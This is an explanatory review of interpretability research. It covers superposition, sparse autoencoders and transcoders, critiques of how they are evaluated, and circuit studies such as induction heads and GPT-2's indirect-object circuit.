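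Whether polysemanticity comes from superposition affects which remedy could work. If a layer has no more features than neurons, and the features are at right angles to one another, rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. Rotation can't do this if the layer has more features than neurons. Chan has no clear example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

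### Evidence from language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations of at most *k* neurons to predict whether a property is present in the text. If a probe works with *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to identify the property, at least on the test data.

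Phrases such as "social security" were a promising place to look for features that share neurons. The model receives the two words as separate tokens, but together they mean something that neither means alone. There are far more common phrases than neurons, and two different phrases cannot end at the same position in a text, so their features would never be active together.

For each of 21 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that did this almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three of them together could still identify "social security", because it activated all three and most other phrases did not. Suppose that "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 3, and another phrase gives one neuron 6 and the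 others 0. That one neuron responds more strongly to the wrong phrase, but the total across all three is higher for "social security", at 9 compared with 6.

This might only mean that the features point in directions unrelated to the neurons. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions after mixing the neurons at random. The neurons identified the phrases better, so they were not an arbitrary set of axes. The weights also fitted the theory's prediction, based on an idealized calculation, that neurons detecting many phrases would have large input weights and strongly negative biases. This pattern was much more pronounced in the first quarter of the layers.

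Some neurons in the middle layers seemed much closer to having a single meaning. One responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Ablating a single French neuron raised prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Proving that such a neuron has only one meaning is very hard, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, which could be an exception or part of what it represents.

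Larger models did not give every feature its own neuron. Properties such as programming languages became easier to identify from a few neurons, but parts of speech and phrases remained about as hard to identify. A larger model may also split a feature, using separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one neuron for all words in capital letters. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons, even if each neuron had a clearer meaning.

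### How far the argument carries over to large models

Researchers have demonstrated superposition directly only in toy models, because those are the only models whose full list of features they know. Gurnee and colleagues showed that real neurons are polysemantic and that a few of them together can identify a phrase, but their 21 phrases were far fewer than the neurons in a layer. To show superposition conclusively, they would have had to identify more features than neurons.

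One argument is that a model must represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. GPT-3, for example, has roughly 5 million neurons and has probably learned about more people than that. The argument is plausible, but a model does not necessarily need a separate feature for everything it can recognize. It could represent a living female footballer by combining features for "living", "female" and "plays football". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe cannot easily distinguish such a combination from superposition. They doubt that combinations of name tokens could account for everything a model has learned about people, but they did not test this.

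Elhage and colleagues rely on a resemblance between toy and real networks. Both have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. As the toy models would predict, InceptionV1 also has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are likely to be rarer. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure about neat arrangements such as the pentagon, and they leave open whether superposition would disappear in sufficiently large models. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that the toy models had unlimited training data, so they did not cover networks that overfit a limited dataset.

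Neurons would still carry information even if superposition were widespread. In the toy models with a privileged basis, features typically corresponded to small sets of neurons. The toy networks also tended to represent features in opposite directions if they never occurred together, and at right angles if they often did. If real networks do the same, studying a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would reveal something about which things rarely appear together, but very little about the network's concept of a cat. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that many neurons are incomplete units than the claim that they are the wrong units.

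The stronger conclusion still appealed to researchers who wanted to understand a whole model. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, and thought that a complete list of its features would help. If each neuron had one meaning, a list of neurons would be enough. Superposition means that the neurons don't provide such a list, and it also makes the weights harder to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the resulting interference between weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one prompt.

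One possible remedy was to train models without superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on activations achieved this but increased error, and Gurnee and colleagues suspected that attempts to remove superposition from real models would either hide it or make the models uncompetitive. The alternative was to search a trained model's activations for the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues warned that a large model might have at least a thousand times as many feature directions as neurons. Researchers nevertheless pursued this approach, mainly with sparse autoencoders.

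## Are features learned by a second network a better unit?

Before turning to second networks, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried to train a language model whose neurons each had a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that this failed even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. It explains why using a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three. Its average prediction error, or loss, is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers instead trained a sparse autoencoder to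 find features in an ordinary model's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations *x* from a model whose own weights stay fixed. Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one direction *d*ᵢ per feature, plus a constant *c*:

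*x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

There are usually many more features than entries in *x*, so the same vector can be built in many ways. Training chooses among them by minimizing

loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where every *d*ᵢ has length 1. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

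In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, and the SAE has a cat feature with direction (1, 0), a car feature with direction (0, 1) and a dog feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). On the word "dog", the neurons' activations are 3 and 4. With *c* = 0 and λ = 0.1, some possible descriptions of this vector are:

| Cat, car, dog | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
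| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Both neurons are active, but the description with the lowest loss uses only the dog feature. The last row shows a side effect of the penalty, which is that understating the activation slightly lowers the loss. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest feature activations, which sets the sparsity directly.

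The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people or for being used by later layers, so if they have these properties, that is evidence in their favour.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE but a different target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual version, which takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output, again with a penalty on feature activations. A transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation and can replace the whole layer, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model.

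This makes it easier to trace circuits. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a researcher who wants to know what caused it has to account for all of them. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* is, apart from the rescaling step between layers,

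*f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ·*e*ⱼ)

The dot product is fixed once training ends, so only *f*ᵢ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5 and *f*ᵢ is 3, feature *i* adds 1.5 to the input of feature *j*. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Later circuit studies often used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers.

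A transcoder feature compares the residual stream with one vector and adds a multiple of another, just as a neuron does in an older, ungated MLP. A transcoder is therefore a wider MLP in which few neurons are active at once, and it may compute the right output through different steps than the original layer. It may also rediscover the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

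### Features scored against neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on its MLP activations and focused on one with 4,096.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. When the researchers ablated it, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to this feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation of 0.91).

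One author scored features and neurons on the same rubric without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how specific an explanation was and whether it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit promoted. The examples came from the full range of activations, not just the strongest, and the rater scored 412 activation intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each unit to predict which tokens it promoted. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

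The gap on the rubric is large, but it comes from a single rater and a tiny model. With only 512 neurons to represent everything it learned about text, the model is close to the worst case for neurons as units of analysis. The SAE also divided the layer's activity into eight times as many units, and narrower units are easier to describe.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model:

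| Features | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rest are called dead features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active.

Many features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another responded to bugs in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it made Claude report an error in code that had none. These interventions show that the features affect the output in ways that fit their descriptions,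 but values so far outside the normal range are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use.

Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Descriptions of 100 random features also predicted activations significantly better than descriptions of 100 random neurons. But the list of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. An SAE would need roughly a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Claude might still represent such a concept by combining broader features.

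### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. One way to measure the error's effect is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the 4,096-feature SAE, the model's loss rose by 21% of the amount it would rise if the whole MLP layer were ablated, so they say the SAE recovers 79% of the loss.

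This measure can overstate an SAE's quality in a large model, because ablating a whole layer, or the residual stream itself, does enormous damage. An alternative is to estimate how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as the model with the SAE inserted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a result from Gao and colleagues, who inserted a 16-million-feature SAE at one layer of GPT-4. The model then performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

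The two measures differ so much because late in training, it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss slightly. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 was equivalent to cutting the training compute by 88%. An SAE with this kind of error can still reveal real features. But it may leave out whatever distinguishes GPT-4 from a much weaker model, so treating its features as a full account would be risky.

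Gao and colleagues found that as features are added to an SAE, its reconstruction error approaches a constant above zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines this remaining error. Even perfect reconstruction would not show that features are a better unit, since a model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique hosted by Stanford, points out that even an SAE with no error and a fixed sparsity would not have a unique set of features.

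### Splitting and absorption

The San Francisco features are an example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In an SAE with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They found three in an SAE with 4,096 features and many more in one with 16,384. One of their SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

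Bricken and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, because a small SAE can summarize a larger one. That view is reasonable if the aim is an overview of the model. But this is a bigger problem for the claim that features are the model's real units, because the researcher's choice of SAE size partly determines whether San Francisco is one unit or eleven.

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A Is for Absorption*, is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "snake", and their directions are at right angles. On "snake", both should have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the SAE tilts the "snake" direction halfway towards the "starts with S" direction, the "snake" feature alone can give the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then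 stays at zero on "snake". Its description would still seem correct on almost every other word, so a researcher using it as a detector would have no warning of the exception. The sparsity penalty directly favors this whenever one feature implies another.

Changes to training can reduce both splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) reports that its SAEs show less of both than other SAEs with similarly good reconstruction. The comparison excludes Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, because they reconstruct activations less well.

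It is hard to tell whether SAEs are improving overall. Chanin (2026) audited the general quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* At some settings, two of the measures gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. When Chanin compared four similar kinds of SAE, only seven of 34 scores reliably separated them, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. The audit did not cover the suite's absorption test.

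### Random networks as a control

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should find much less. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features per SAE and then used them to judge which tokens activated each feature.

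In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found earlier: features from a one-layer model with shuffled weights were clearly worse. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. The random models' scores must therefore have come from the text, because even a random network passes on information about which token it received.

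The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* offers the plausible defence that SAEs on random networks find many features that respond to a single token, which are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues' own data support this. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few.

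The control is therefore stronger evidence against the average score than against the features. It also weakens one argument against neurons, since some of the features' advantage on automated scores could come from units that only detect a token.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. One popular type explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. An SAE that kept the 20 largest activations on each input recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them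 common features.

On activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had partly random components. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to facts, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. The best matches mostly came from SAEs whose directions started at random but could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, which still lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. When the directions could not move, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell from at least 0.72 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

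### Simple baselines

Several teams tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, leaving aside the question of which features are real. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (March 2025) tried to detect users with harmful intent from the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model. They compared SAE features with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of all the activations and learn the weights from labelled examples. The hardest test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

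The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on this test. A classifier based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only half the gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 datasets. SAE features beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary prompts steered a model's output better than SAE features did.

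One reply is that these tests favour the alternatives, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an SAE can find something nobody was looking for. The DeepMind team used SAE features to find formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover flaws in datasets, although a researcher would need to think of trying them.

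It is also possible that the model has no single feature for harmful intent and represents it with many others. In that case, a few features from even a perfect SAE would do worse than a probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it does not easily explain another of their results. Probes that could use the SAE's entire reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

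The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these and other negative results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same group as the 113-dataset comparison, still describes work on more ambitious versions as reasonable. These results do not show that neurons are better units, since the main comparison was with probes, which do not divide a model into parts.

### Components of the weights

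Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, object to SAEs and transcoders for a more basic reason. The second network has a different structure from the original, so its features do not correspond to particular weights that a researcher could inspect or edit. Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, instead divides the weights themselves into parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

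*W* ≈ Σ *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ

Each piece measures how far its input points along *v* and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. Splitting an MLP's input matrix into its neurons' weight vectors is one such decomposition. The method can also find pieces that span several neurons, and more pieces than the matrix has rows.

The researchers choose the pieces by training a helper network that gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 on every token. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces are important at once. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. If one piece raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both must therefore count as important.

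The same requirement discourages splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, the tests would often leave several copies switched on, and their combined output would be too large. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

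The largest model they have decomposed so far has four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 are important on an average token. With only the important pieces, the model performs as well as one trained with 8% to 12% of the compute, depending on the cutoff for importance. This is similar to the GPT-4 result, but it covers every layer instead of one, in a much smaller model.

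In some decompositions, certain pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along *v* or against it. The two poles of a gated neuron pose the same problem. The decomposition held up for about 20 steps of a search for damaging combinations but failed by step 160, so some pieces the helper network marked as unimportant could still change the output.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

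Almost any unit can come out ahead, depending on what a study measures. *TRAIL-UKB*, from November 2026, compared several units in a transformer that models patients' disease histories. When the researchers kept only strongly active coordinates of the model's hidden state, simple rules captured their activity better than that of SAE features (a median score of 0.751 against 0.699). But these coordinates left 81% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE.

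Reconstruction and sparsity therefore have to be compared together. All the neurons in a layer reproduce its activations exactly, but thousands of them may be active. An SAE might use 300 active features and leave a third of the variance unexplained. A fair test would allow the same number of active neurons as SAE features, then measure how much of the model's behaviour each set preserves. Both sets should also come from the same part of the model. Templeton and colleagues compared features from the residual stream with neurons from MLP layers, so their result partly reflects the difference between those parts.

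A fair comparison of description scores should also give both kinds of unit the same explainer, texts and range of activations, and as many descriptions as each unit needs, including one for each pole of a gated neuron. Smith and colleagues warn that averaging scores over randomly chosen features can hide a few that are hard to interpret but active on a large share of tokens, and suggest weighting each score by how often the feature is active. Running the same test on a random network would show how much of a score comes from the text alone.

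Training can also bias the comparison, because SAEs, transcoders and weight components are optimized for particular objectives, while neurons are not optimized for any of these tests. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method on its standard objective, their weight components preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders at equal sparsity, under all three ways they counted active parts. When they trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives, their components no longer led consistently.

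## How does a circuit study work, and how does it differ from a study of neurons?

Knowing what each unit of a model responds to would still leave open how the units work together, which is the subject of circuit studies. These became a research programme in 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space.
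2. The weights that connect features form circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is known as universality.

Olah and colleagues mostly studied single neurons, and considered other directions when a neuron was polysemantic, so their first claim did not treat features as an alternative to neurons.

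### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The researchers gave seven arguments for this interpretation. Four rely on what activates the neurons: feature visualization, dataset images, drawn curves, and images rotated until one neuron's activation faded and the next one's rose. The other three rely on connections: the weights into the neurons, how later neurons use their output, and an attempt to rebuild the neurons by hand.

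*Curve Detectors* examines the neurons' responses. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated one neuron. The strongest activations reliably came from curves. But most activations were weak, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's activation overall. Part of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The neuron could still have a second function, but it would have to be rare.

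The weights provided separate evidence. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, covering neighbouring positions in the image, connects each curve detector to each of the simpler curve detectors in the layer before. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, which suppress it.

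In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this account to set a network's weights by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations roughly as the original neurons did. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, although the original neurons also have many smaller incoming weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

The evidence for universality was weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they called this evidence anecdotal and had not compared the circuits systematically. If circuits differ greatly between models, researchers will have to study each new model from scratch.

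### Induction heads

Weights are harder to interpret in a transformer, partly because attention determines which tokens influence one another, and attention changes with the text. At each token position, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to the key's position. The head then copies information, called the value, mainly from the positions that get the most attention.

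The first widely used circuit in language models was the induction head, which works together with a head in an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how the pair continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now contains the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
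2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches this information. The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the attended token's logit.

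They also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot contain the pair of heads, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture to let a key include information about the previous token.

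In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence and no ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported ablations in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens at chance level, and the largest model did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The task used synthetic sequences that a model could predict only from patterns in the context, so the result does not show how much ordinary in-context learning depends on these heads.

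### The indirect object circuit

Olah and colleagues' circuits consisted of features and the weights between them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used whole attention heads as their units and searched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small for those that produce one behaviour. Later circuit studies usually followed this approach.

The model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

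The measure ignores every word except the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it predicts a name. The average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because it counts any other word as a mistake.

The researchers paired each sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence has no single right answer. Patching a head's output from the second sentence into the first removes information about which name to choose but keeps most of the information about grammar.

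Ordinary patching affects everything that depends on the patched head, so it cannot isolate a single connection. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which measures how one head, the sender, directly affects a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or an input to a later head, such as its query.

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the output of every head.
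2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Record the new value at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the one just recorded. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

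The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Main role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
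| Backup name movers | 8 | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Carry information about the first "John" to the next token, for the induction heads to match |

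Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject) could reduce attention to "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed one or both. The results approximately followed

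logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*

where each variable is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *name* is 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. When both were reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John". Position mattered more than twice as much as the name. The heads mostly pass along a pointer to the first "John", which an inspection of the words they attend to would not have revealed.

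Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they checked whether they had missed any heads. To their surprise, ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

### How well does the circuit explain the behaviour?

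To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They also found that every head in the circuit mattered. For each one, they identified a set of other heads to ablate, and ablating the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

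However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. By this measure it did at least as well as the full circuit, even though the model can use the omitted heads for the task.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. If a circuit is complete, ablating any set of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present. The heads in their circuit can form about 67 million sets, too many to test individually, so they tested random sets and whole groups of heads. The full circuit passed these tests, and the smaller one clearly failed. But when they searched for sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most, the full circuit's logit difference was as much as 3.09 away from the model's.

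Later studies often use simpler scores, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Arora and colleagues define in the same way. Let *m*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full model, *m*(*C*) the value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, *m*(*M*∖*C*) the value when the circuit itself is ablated, and *m*(∅) the value when all the units under study are ablated. Then

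faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(*M*∖*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, the completeness score measures how much of the behaviour the circuit misses.

In an invented model, the logit difference is 1 when all units are ablated. Restoring unit A, unit B or both raises it by 3. Restoring unit C adds 1, so the full model has a logit difference of 5.

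| Circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the circuit of A and B, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, and completeness is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. Adding B to A does not change faithfulness, but completeness shows that A alone was a poor account, because B can replace it. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out units that work against the right answer.

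The scores also depend on how large a circuit the researcher accepts. Marks and colleagues studied how a model chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, and the one they kept had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Other researchers have questioned whether even a high faithfulness score shows that an explanation is correct.

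Wang and colleagues also used their account of the circuit to make the model err more often. The account implies that the model detects which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between a sentence that introduces John and Mary and one in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

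The largest gap in the explanation is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the circuit scored 87% with all of the model's neurons still in place and unexplained. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first was removed, but not when all of those later MLPs were removed.

### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm named ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of unit. ACDC then starts at the output and works backwards through the model:

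1. Take one connection and replace the activation it carries with the activation from a contrasting prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Then test the next one.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

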